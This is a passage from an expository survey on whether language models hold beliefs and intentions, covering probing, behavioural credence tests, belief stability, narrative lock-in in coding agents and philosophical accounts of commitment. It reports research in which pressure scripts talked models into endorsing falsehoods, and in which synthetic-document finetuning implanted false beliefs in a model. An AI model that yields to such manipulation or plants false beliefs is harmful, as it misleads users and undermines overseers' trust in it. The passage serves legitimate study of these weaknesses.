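Other researchers doubt that steering acts on anything like a belief. According to *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), probes and steering target statistics of the answers a model would give, which have little to do with the concepts the probes are named after. If that is right, steering along a "truth" direction changes which answers are likely without acting through any judgement about what is true. This would be a serious problem for representationalists, but superficialists could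 accept it because they think belief consists largely of tendencies to answer.

How much the moderate coherence matters depends on the standard of comparison. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people's beliefs aren't fully coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures stability from probe readings, found little exact coherence in those readings, but modest adjustments made most of them coherent. It treats the readings as estimates of how well the model's representations support a claim, and warns against taking them for direct observations of the model's credences. That caution seems right, because incoherent readings could come from an incoherent model or a poor probe, and we can't tell which from the readings alone.

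### Truth in the text

Even a probe that met all four criteria well might be measuring something other than the model's beliefs. A model can register whether a passage's claims are true, or whether they fit what came before, without being committed to any of them, much as a proofreader can.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had one model read text and trained a linear probe on that model's activations to detect statements that the source material didn't support. The probe worked regardless of which model had written the text. Because it had access only to the reader's activations, it can't have depended on the writer's internal state. When a researcher probes a model while it processes its own output, the model is both reader and writer, and a low probe score may mean only that the sentence fits badly with the rest of the text.

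Context causes a related difficulty. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the output of such probes for a sentence can depend on the related sentences before it. Some of this dependence is appropriate, since new evidence should change beliefs. But the context may also contain a story, or the model's own earlier guesses. If the coding agent has written three times that the fault lies in the time-zone function, a probe might give that claim a high score because of the repetition, even though every test so far has gone against it.

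A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by putting the same assertion in a novel, a test report and the agent's own notes, and checking whether the agent acts on it in each case. This test relies on behavioural evidence, which Friedman and Duede argue any claim about a model's beliefs needs.

### Sixteen questions and one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measure belief from behaviour alone. They ask whether an observer can infer a single number from some of a model's answers about a case and use it to predict the others. If so, they say, it is useful to describe the model as having a degree of belief.

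The cases covered three subjects, with 500 cases in each. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. One patient was a 70-year-old man who didn't smoke and reported no diabetes or high blood pressure. Other cases came from Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves, and the model judged whether a particular player was one. In the rest, the model read a description of a social science experiment and said which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

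Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked for a judgement of likelihood, as a number, as a range, or as a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or to accept a bet that he was ill.

Smolin and Wilder assume that one hidden number, z, underlies all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the model's credence that the patient is ill, or that the player is a werewolf. They restrict how z can relate to the answers, because a single number with a complicated enough decoding rule could reproduce any pattern of answers. A higher z must always make "screen" more likely, and the model's stated probability must equal z on average.

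They fitted the rest of the relationship on one set of cases and tested it on another. For a new patient, they might infer z from only the model's three judgements of likelihood, then use it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the judgements from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, which measures how often the predictions correctly order pairs of cases where the model's answers differed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

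The nine models ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The most capable ones scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three subjects, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models did much worse. Their choices became more likely as z rose, but only weakly and with a lot of noise, whereas the strong models nearly always acted when z passed a fixed point. The comparison may make some of the weaker models look better than they are, because Smolin and Wilder dropped any case where one of the 16 answers was unreadable, which removed more than a third of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

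Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference to the predictions. If a model's decisions had depended on both its credence and a separate factor that varied between patients, such as how much sympathy a profile aroused, the second number should have improved the predictions, so the result counts against this rival explanation.

Smolin and Wilder ranked the models by a general index of capability rather than by size. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (2026) measured consistency with a different, multiple-choice test and found that further training on code and mathematics improved it, but making models larger did not on its own. So coherence may come more from particular kinds of training than from scale.

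### From a credence to a choice

Many of the decisions came with explicit stakes. One prompt might call for screening the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. Another version made missing a case twice as bad as screening a healthy person, and a third offered a bet that gained 2 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point if he wasn't. Someone who cares only about the average outcome should make the same choice in all three, despite the different wording.

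To see why, let p be the probability that the patient is ill. If screening a healthy person counts as a loss of 1, a missed case counts as a loss of 2. The expected loss is 1 − p with screening and 2p without it, so screening is better when p is above 1/3. The bet gains 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, points on average, which is positive above the same threshold. At p = 0.4, the expected loss is 0.6 with screening and 0.8 without it, and the bet gains 0.2 points on average. In general, if a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

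Real models don't switch cleanly from "no" to "yes" at the threshold, so Smolin and Wilder use a formula for the chance that the model acts:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit z − logit τ]

Here τ is the threshold that the prompt implies, and the logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). β measures how sharply the model's choices respond to the gap between its credence and the threshold, and α measures its general leaning towards acting or not acting.

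In an invented example, the credence z is 0.4, the threshold τ is 1/3 and α is 0. The odds are 2/3 for z and 1/2 for τ, so their ratio is 4/3, which has a logarithm of about 0.288. If β is 4, the right-hand side is about 1.15, which corresponds to a 76% chance of acting. If β is 1, the right-hand side is 0.288 and the chance is 57%. Both models have the same credence and threshold, but the second is only slightly more likely to act than not. If β is 4 and α is −1, the chance falls from 76% to 54%, and the model is more likely than not to act only when its credence is above about 39%.

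Separating a credence from its use in this way helps explain answers that seem to contradict each other. A model might say that an event is 60% likely and then turn down a bet on it at 2:1. It may have no stable view of the event, or it may have one but also a tendency to avoid bets. Smolin and Wilder found signs of the second in weaker models, which often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described differently. They add that this needn't be irrational, since many people are wary of bets. In the strongest model, the differences between framings largely disappeared.

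They also tested whether the formula carried over to new situations by fitting it on two of the three framings, or two of the three subjects, and predicting choices in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed highly accurate even when both the framing and the subject were new. For weaker models, they became considerably less accurate. Accurate prediction in new situations is stronger evidence than the main result, because a predictor that had only learned how a given model answers kidney questions would be little use for predicting its choices in Werewolf.

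In the strongest models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking capable models about their beliefs now looks like a good method for problems like these, although Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that asking isn't enough because a model may just produce a plausible reply. A model's account of its reasons may be less reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), models chose between pairs of invented options. Their choices followed a predictable pattern, but the feature that a model named as most important only partly matched the one that seemed to drive its choices.

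### Branching a model after it has reasoned

Smolin and Wilder's method also bears on whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single run of it. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about each case five separate times, without asking for a number. From the end of each piece of reasoning, they then asked for a probability five separate times. With 30 cases, that made 750 answers per model in each subject.

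About half of the variation between the model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came first. If reasoning made no difference to the model's view, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning. The same model, given the same patient, could reach different credences because its reasoning varied by chance.

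A second experiment started from 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each. Smolin and Wilder tried to predict a run's decisions from its own stated probabilities, and then from those of a different run on the same case. The different run's probabilities usually helped somewhat, so runs of one model tend to have similar beliefs. The run's own probabilities generally predicted better, sometimes by a wide margin, so beliefs also depend on the instance. Two copies of a coding agent that start from the same failed test might differ considerably in how confident they are about where the fault lies, and a harness that restarts the agent without its earlier reasoning may change its beliefs as well as its memory.

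### Beyond yes-or-no problems

A sceptic can accept these results and still deny that the models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder admit. A simple medical formula that compares a computed risk score with a threshold would pass their test almost perfectly, at least for kidney disease, and few people think such a formula believes that a patient is ill. Unlike the formula, the capable models pass across unrelated subjects, in ordinary language, without anyone having programmed the rule. An interpretationist will probably find this persuasive, but a representationalist will want to know how the models do it. Every prompt told the model to reason before it answered, so a model could sometimes estimate a probability in writing and then compare it with the threshold, without any lasting internal state that anyone would call a credence.

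The test also covers a narrow kind of choice. Each case gives the model all the relevant facts and two possible answers, and the model decides once. After its third failed repair, the coding agent has several options, and its choice will change the evidence it has for its next decision. That choice depends on its credence that the fault is in the function, but also on the drawbacks of each option and its credence that it can make the repair at all. It may also have lost part of the record by then. Smolin and Wilder leave to future work the question of whether beliefs predict behaviour as well outside single decisions. A model that always acts sensibly on a credence of 0.4 could still go wrong over many steps if that credence shifted between steps for no good reason.

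## Whether a model's beliefs hold under challenge

A model should change its beliefs in response to evidence, but not pressure alone, so neither changing an answer nor sticking to it is good in itself. In the calendar case, a coding agent makes a mistake if it drops a correct diagnosis because the owner sounds annoyed, or if it explains away log evidence that the fault lies elsewhere.

Evidence and pressure are hard to separate because even a bare "are you sure?" can be weak evidence of a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* avoids this problem by requiring only consistency. A model may be stubborn or compliant overall, but on average it shouldn't defer more often when it is confident of its answer than when it is unsure. Researchers can check this without deciding how strongly a user's doubt counts as evidence, though a model could meet the requirement and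 still give in far too easily.

### Stability among a model's other beliefs

Samantha Dies, Branden Fitelson and Tina Eliassi-Rad argue in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* that how firmly a model holds a claim depends on how the claim fits with everything else the model accepts, as well as on the probability the model gives it. A model may give similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" while also finding it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile, because the model has left open a possibility that would overturn it.

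The idea comes from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. According to the Lockean thesis, to believe a claim is to give it a probability above some threshold. Leitgeb's Humean thesis adds that the probability must stay above the threshold when the believer supposes, one at a time, each of the other claims she doesn't disbelieve. These include the claims she accepts and those on which she suspends judgement. A single failure is enough to make the belief unstable. Dies and colleagues turn this into a matter of degree, which they call graded belief stability:

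γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x)

Here P is the belief, x ranges over the other claims the model accepts or leaves undecided, and t is the belief threshold. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given that x is true.

In an invented case, the threshold is 0.8, and the coding agent gives a probability of 0.9 both to "the failing test expects the right date" and to "the fault is in the time-zone function". It accepts or leaves open ten other claims. One of them, which it thinks 25% likely, is that an older version of the program wrote the stored dates. If that is true, the agent gives the time-zone theory a probability of only 0.6, which is below the threshold. If it is false, the agent is certain of the theory, so the theory's overall probability is still 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.9.

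If four more of the ten claims bring the theory below 0.8, its graded stability is 5/10, or 0.5. If only one of the ten brings the claim about the test below 0.8, that claim's graded stability is 9/10, or 0.9. The two probabilities alone don't show this difference. Leitgeb's all-or-nothing standard doesn't show it either, because both claims fail at least once.

Dies and colleagues estimated such probabilities with probes in 12 models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. The probes sorted each statement as true, false or neither, and "neither" counted as suspended judgement. The training data included statements about made-up things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," as clear examples of "neither". To estimate the conditional probabilities, they joined two statements in the form "Given x, P" and probed the result. They set each model's threshold at the lowest "true"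 reading among the statements that its probe classed as beliefs.

The 12 models' average belief stability had a median of 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for which drugs treat which conditions, and 0.74 for word meanings. Larger models were not consistently more stable. A belief's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, and the same beliefs tended to be unusually fragile across models. This overlap might reflect something about the models' beliefs, but it might also come from the statements themselves or from the shared method of probing.

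To find out whether stability matters for behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. They asked each model whether a statement was true, then challenged it three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 10 of the 12 models in each of the three domains. But the differences were small. The median difference in movement per challenge was between 0.011 and 0.026, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, and the 95% confidence interval lay wholly above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The measure counts movement in either direction, so a model that grew more confident under challenge would also score as having moved.

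The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the newest dated from March 2025, so the results may not carry over to current frontier systems. The stability scores also depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. A second method ranked beliefs similarly but gave scores closer to 1, so 0.88 has little meaning outside this set-up. A false belief that survived every counterargument would also count as highly stable, which is why Dies and colleagues say developers shouldn't treat stability as a score to maximise.

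### Advice from a source of known accuracy

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the researchers knew how much a model should change its confidence in response to advice. A question like "Are you sure?" doesn't determine an exact amount. The researchers asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then showed it made-up advice that they said came from another model with an accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first model's answer, disagreed with it, or left the answer blank. They also varied whether the first model could see its own earlier answer or only "xx" in its place.

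Bayes' rule gives the correct response. Suppose the model is 80% confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. The adviser would say this with probability 0.3 if b were correct and 0.7 if a were correct, so the model's confidence in b should be

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

If the adviser says a, the model should become less sure of b but keep it as its answer. If the adviser says b instead, the model's confidence in b should rise to about 0.90. A model whose confidence in b fell to 0.46 on hearing a would have moved about twice as far as the advice justified, and would switch to a for no good reason.

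The main results come from testing Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on 2,000 questions. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when that answer was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed with it or when there was no advice. Seeing its first answer also made the model more confident, although its earlier choice was not new evidence about the correct answer. When advice went against its answer, the model lost more confidence than Bayes' rule allows, and it gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency to keep a first answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models.

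The same model can therefore be too stubborn in some situations and too easily swayed in others. But departures from Bayes' rule aren't always harmful. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* compares several ways for models to update on evidence and finds that rules of thumb often lead to better results on the final task than exact Bayesian updating. This is probably because exact updating from wrong probabilities leads to wrong conclusions. This problem applies less to the latitude experiment, because Kumaran and colleagues first rescaled Gemma's confidence to roughly match how often the model was right.

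A coding agent normally sees its earlier answers at every step, because the harness sends them back each time. If the latitude result also holds for coding agents, merely rereading "the fault is in the time-zone function" could make the agent more confident in that diagnosis. A harness could counter this by occasionally removing the earlier diagnoses and prompting the agent for a new one based on the test results alone.

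### What accumulates in the context

Longer exchanges and reading material also change what models say they believe. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a long task and then asked the question again. In one task, two models from different companies debated a moral dilemma or whether to comply with a possibly unsafe request. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs and Claude 4 Sonnet had changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant facts, the figure rose to 72.7%.

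Models also changed their answers in a task where nobody was trying to persuade them. Each model read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive writers and then answered political survey questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The changes were smaller when a model did its own research on the web, perhaps because it then kept only short excerpts and summaries in its context.

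Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models' behaviour changed. For plastics, they had the model complete a task in which it could choose plastic utensils or an alternative. GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6% of cases after debates, and Grok 4's shifted in 23.3% after reading. Both figures are slightly lower than those for stated beliefs, but Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour shifted in 40.0% of cases after debates, far more often than its stated beliefs did. Under sustained persuasion, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Asking an agent whether it has changed its mind may therefore miss changes in its behaviour.

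It is less clear that the models did anything wrong. A model that finds an argument convincing in a debate about a moral dilemma ought to change its answer. On factual questions, a changed answer may be a correction. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues avoid the problem with factual questions in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is acceptable, so that a model's ability to solve the task doesn't obscure whether it is consistent.

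Geng and colleagues tested whether the content of the reading was responsible for the shift. For each survey topic, they masked the sentences closest to it in meaning. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and the same share with the 200 closest sentences masked. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. If so, much of the shift was a response to something other than evidence, since a passage unrelated to plastics gives no reason to change one's mind about them. But their figures only partly support this conclusion. Grok 4 also changed 90.0% of its answers after reading only the 50 closest sentences, so the relevant sentences were enough by themselves. Some of the unmasked sentences may also have been relevant in ways that a measure of similarity in meaning doesn't detect.

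### Claims that almost nobody gives up

People are more sure of some beliefs than of any argument against them. Someone who can't find the flaw in a proof that motion is impossible will still walk to the door. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) investigates whether language models hold any claims this firmly. It considers five candidates: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Apollo moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Many other beliefs depend on most of these, though fewer depend on the one about Madrid.

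Each conversation began with a false statement, such as "The Earth is flat", which the model rejected. The researchers then pressured it in four ways. They argued that it had no real knowledge because it only repeated its training data. They appealed to friendship and asked it to trust them over anonymous texts. They used its own admissions against it, and they criticised the way it argued, for instance accusing it of finding a graceful exit whenever it had to commit itself. They offered no evidence about the statement. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only expressed some uncertainty or discussed the statement as a hypothesis.

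All eight models from 2025 gave way, usually within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough to sway every one. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models.

Their eight successors, tested in February 2026, varied much more. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini gave way on all five claims and GPT-5.2 on none. When they asked DeepSeek Reasoner to choose between its training texts and the user, it chose the user and declared the Earth flat. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that evolution is false, then took it back when they asked it to repeat this without caveats. Claude Opus 4.6 described the manipulation step by step, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended the conversation.

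In the later version, the researchers pressed the resistant models further, and these gave way too. They typically conceded that their confidence only reflected patterns in data, then accepted that this was true of particular facts, and finally withdrew the claim. The models seem to have yielded to pressure rather than evidence. The argument that training data might be wrong applies equally to every claim, including the user's, so it gives no particular reason to think that the Earth is flat.

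The models held on to their beliefs only as long as they had a rebuttal. Sokol and colleagues note that no model, when it gave way, took the obvious option of admitting that it couldn't answer the argument but keeping the belief anyway. They conclude that the models treated these claims as open to argument.

The results are weak evidence of how often this happens, because each model had five conversations about each claim and a single lapse in any of them counted as giving way. Suspending judgement also counted as much as endorsing the false statement, although a model that, after an hour of sceptical philosophy, won't estimate the probability that the moon landings happened has made a much smaller mistake than one that says they were faked. No one tried the same script on people, some of whom might also give way just to end the conversation.

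It is also unclear what the models believed afterwards. After stating that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described ships receding into the distance without dipping below the horizon. It may have changed its belief, or it may have been telling a story. By the standard of Schwitzgebel's belief\*, the answer would depend partly on whether the model then planned a long flight as though the Earth were flat.

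A further test, described in the supplement, gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality through its standing instructions. Under extended pressure, it then gave way on the moon landings and answered 50% when asked for a number. Sokol and colleagues infer that its earlier firmness didn't reflect a stable view of the world, since people keep their deepest beliefs when their manner changes. But if beliefs belong to the character that a model plays, as some philosophers think, the friendly GPT-5.2 may be a different believer from the one that had held firm. The test is more damaging to the view that the belief belongs to the model itself.

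### Facts that researchers implant

Training can also give a model firm but false beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (350°F is usual). They compared three methods. The simplest was a persuasive prompt, and the second altered the parts of the network associated with a fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model further on 40,000 artificial news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the false claim as established fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

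They then measured how deep each belief went. A deep belief should affect tasks that depend on it only indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven. It should also survive scrutiny and argument, and the model's internal representation of it should resemble that of genuine knowledge.

Altering parts of the network worked badly throughout. Prompting worked well on the indirect tasks, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. Its internal states also differed from those for facts it had learned in the ordinary way. In Friedman and Duede's terms, the prompted model accepted the claim without believing it.

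The synthetic documents were much more effective. The model kept most of its implanted beliefs even when Slocum and colleagues told it that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. It also kept them through a four-turn debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions, and it often tried to convince Claude that Claude was mistaken. The exceptions were claims that conflict with basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

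*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a model trained on synthetic documents, each preceded by the relevant fact in the prompt. The model believed facts in its prompt more firmly than an ordinary model would, but less firmly than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. It still gave up those beliefs after several turns of push-back.

This suggests that what the coding agent learned in training will often be harder to dislodge than what it reads during the job. An owner may have more trouble arguing it out of a general misconception about time zones than out of something it discovered that afternoon. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted facts in these experiments were false and contradicted what the model had already learned, whereas the rest of the program's behaviour supports a true test result.

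### Narrative lock-in

An agent can also become too attached to an explanation that exists only in its context. *Let It Go* describes a failure called narrative lock-in, in which an agent mistakes a fluent, self-consistent explanation for the established facts of its task. The explanation becomes part of the agent's working record and affects how it reads new evidence, its plans and its next actions. Corrections from the user often fail to make the agent abandon the explanation. Built-in critics and instructions to reflect often fail too, because they may start from the same false premise.

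In the calendar case, the agent might write in its notes that the time-zone function fails when the clocks change. It plans its next edits around this diagnosis, and the harness includes the diagnosis in every later summary. When the owner reports that some wrong dates are in months when no clocks change, the agent adds a special case for those months. Her message contradicts the diagnosis, but it is one line in a context written almost entirely on the basis that the diagnosis is correct. If the agent asks another model to review its work and supplies its own summary as background, the reviewer will probably look for faults in the edits without questioning the diagnosis.

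The same agent might have abandoned a correct diagnosis if the owner had simply told it that it was wrong. Similarly, the model in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment held on to an answer it could see but reacted too strongly to direct disagreement. Lock-in may partly come from the same tendency to keep visible earlier answers, though choosing between two latitudes is very different from following a plan an agent has developed over hours. It may also matter that the owner's report doesn't contradict the agent outright. The agent has to infer that her evidence conflicts with its theory, and the theory affects how it reads the evidence.

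*Let It Go* tests for lock-in across eight kinds of task and four models, and reports that researchers can produce it reliably. It also proposes a remedy called Nexus, which keeps supervision separate from the agent doing the work. One component logs what the agent does, another keeps a structured record of the situation outside the agent's own account, and a third steps in when the agent's claims don't match the evidence. Results that the paper calls preliminary suggest that Nexus helps agents recover from mistaken accounts of their tasks. The approach makes sense if lock-in comes from what the agent keeps rereading, because the supervisor can work from the test results and edits instead of the agent's account of them.

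## What a commitment is, and where an AI agent keeps one

A coding agent that sticks to a mistaken diagnosis is being stubborn about a belief, which is different from being determined to finish the job. Suppose a calendar shows meetings on the wrong day, and an agent thinks time zones are the cause. It might drop that theory as soon as it finds contrary evidence in a log, and still keep working until every meeting falls on the right day. Another agent might defend the theory through ten messages from the owner and then abandon the repair.

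Belief and commitment differ in what should change when they don't match the world. When the test fails, the agent should change its belief if it believed the test passes, but should change the program if it intends to make the test pass. Desires also aim at changing the world, but they can conflict with one another indefinitely. The owner can want the repair finished tonight and want to spend no more money on it. Once she intends to pay for another hour of work, she has chosen between the two.

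A prediction and an intention can have the same wording. Someone who says "I'll miss the early train tomorrow" is usually making a forecast. If she catches the train, her forecast was wrong, but she hasn't failed to do something she intended. A language model's "I will check the database next" could be either. It looks more like an intention if the agent then checks the database, and if it returns to that task instead of revising its statement when it finds that it has drifted back to the time-zone function.

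An instruction comes from someone else. The harness sends the owner's request back to the model at every step, so an agent that merely obeys the latest copy could look committed for hours. By contrast, a builder who has taken on a job can keep going without rereading the customer's letter each morning.

### Intentions as parts of plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, rather than reducing them to beliefs and desires as many philosophers have tried to do. These plans organise what people do over time and with each other. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman distinguishes intending to start his car later today from intending to start it now. The future-directed kind matters more for persistence, because it has to last through whatever happens before the action.

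One of Bratman's examples is an intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles what he will do then, so he can stop weighing whether to stay. He doesn't reconsider it without a good reason. It also gives him a new problem, how to get to the airport, which he must solve in time to keep his plans coherent. And it rules out other options, such as accepting a dinner invitation for the same evening.

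A coding agent that had settled on looking for the fault in the database would show the same pattern. It would stop weighing whether to look in the database or the time-zone function, and a minor surprise wouldn't make it reconsider. It would work out how to get access to the stored dates, and it would reject a plan to replace the database that afternoon.

Bratman thinks that people need such states because they have limited time to reason and need to coordinate with others. Much of the stability comes from habit, since people usually don't think about whether to reconsider a plan. A critic has replied that stability needs no special habits, because reasoning takes time in any real system, and so every system must leave some questions closed while it works on others. If that is right, any agent that can't think about everything at once will resist reconsideration to some degree, and stability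 alone is weak evidence of commitment.

### The persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, turned part of Bratman's account into logic, partly to provide specifications for artificial agents. Their central idea is the persistent goal, which they define by stating when an agent may drop it:

P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

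Here x is the agent and p is what it is trying to bring about, such as "the calendar shows the right dates". The first clause states that x has the goal that p, which is false now, will become true later. The second states that x believes p is false now. The third makes the goal persistent by requiring x to come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true (□¬p) before it drops the goal. An agent with a persistent goal therefore can't drop it out of boredom or because something easier came up.

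This definition has an odd result. Suppose the owner scraps the program. The repair is still unfinished and still possible, so neither exit is open and the agent has to keep working. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call this kind of commitment fanatical. Cohen and Levesque's second version makes the goal relative to a reason, q, by adding a third exit:

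BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

If the agent's reason q is that the owner still uses the program, the agent may stop once it believes that she doesn't. The reason can also be another goal or someone else's intention, and Cohen and Levesque use this to derive a preliminary account of commitments between people.

They also show how an agent can foresee a side effect without intending it. For example, an agent may expect its repair to slow the calendar down. If the calendar is still as fast as before, the agent has no reason to slow it down, because slowness was never its goal. Munindar Singh later showed that the theory contains inconsistencies and allows some absurd scenarios, and others have revised the definitions in response.

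Under these definitions, every condition for dropping a commitment depends on what the agent believes, whether or not the belief is true. If the agent runs the wrong test, sees it pass and concludes that the calendar works, its commitment ends. The same happens if three failures lead it to believe, wrongly, that no repair is possible. In both cases the agent has fully kept its commitment, but the calendar is still broken. An agent's commitments are therefore only as reliable as its beliefs, which makes the unstable beliefs of language models a practical problem. Sokol and colleagues talked every model they tested out of claims as well established as the Earth being round. An owner who keeps insisting that a bug can't be fixed might release an agent from a repair it could have made.

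The definition can also make an agent persist for too long. An agent that gives the repair a 2% chance of success doesn't believe that it is impossible, so under the basic version it must keep trying, however much effort that takes. A designer could let q be "another attempt is worth the effort", but the agent would then have to judge this well, and the logic doesn't specify how a rational agent should do so.

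### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should check its reasons is partly an empirical question. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied it in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simulated grid called Tileworld. Their agents scored points by reaching holes that appeared and vanished, and the grid kept changing while an agent planned. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step.

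When the grid changed slowly, bold agents did better, because cautious ones wasted time reviewing plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, and planning didn't take too long, cautious agents did better, because they noticed sooner that a target had disappeared or that a closer one had appeared. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plans by default but reconsidered after particular events, such as when the target disappeared, and these did better than agents that were simply bold. Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack had already proposed a similar design for AI systems, in which the agent by default ignores options that are incompatible with its current plans, while a separate component checks for options important enough to override that default.

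By this standard, a coding agent can be bold when nobody else is changing the program it is working on, but should check more often when colleagues are editing the same database. The comparison covers only part of what happens after a failed repair, because a plan in Tileworld fails when the world changes. When the agent's first three repairs failed, the world had stayed the same and the evidence about it had changed.

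### Looking for intentions inside a model

The philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether language models contain anything that functions as an intention. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, he describes five features that philosophers associate with intentions. Intentions have a directive function, which is to produce behaviour rather than describe the world. They can concern the near or distant future, and they can be abstract or detailed. They involve commitment, which for Williams includes choosing among incompatible options and staying with the choice. They also play a role in planning.

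He compares two kinds of internal representation with this list. The first is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues found while studying how models learn a task from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will continue with "down". Todd and colleagues isolated a pattern of activation that seems to represent the task of finding an opposite. When they inserted this pattern into a model processing the word "common" with no examples, the model produced "rare".

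The second comes from research at Anthropic on how Claude writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude had written any of the second line. It made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and also affected the words leading up to it, so Claude was at least partly planning the line around its rhyme.

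Williams finds good evidence of planning here and some evidence of directive function, with two complications. The first is that, on a stricter view, a state's function depends on why training produced it. If training selected a state for predicting other people's text, that state may direct the model's own output only as a side effect. The second is that a model generates nothing while reading a prompt, so the same representation might describe the text then and direct the output later.

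The match is weakest on commitment. Other possible endings, such as "habit", were active alongside "rabbit", and all of them influenced the line. If Claude writes the couplet several times, the endings may differ. A person can want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but it would be very strange to intend both. The model seems to lean towards several outcomes without settling on one. Williams allows that researchers may yet find a further state that settles the choice, but he suspects these networks can solve their tasks well enough without it.

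The couplet may be a harsh test, though. A poet who starts a line with two rhymes in mind hasn't chosen yet, which isn't a failure to commit. A language model may make part of its choice in the text it writes. Once Claude has written "starving", it can't take the word back, and some endings no longer fit. A coding agent that writes "Next I will check the stored dates" could narrow its options in the same way over many more steps. If so, someone who looks only at activations will miss part of what keeps the agent following its plan.

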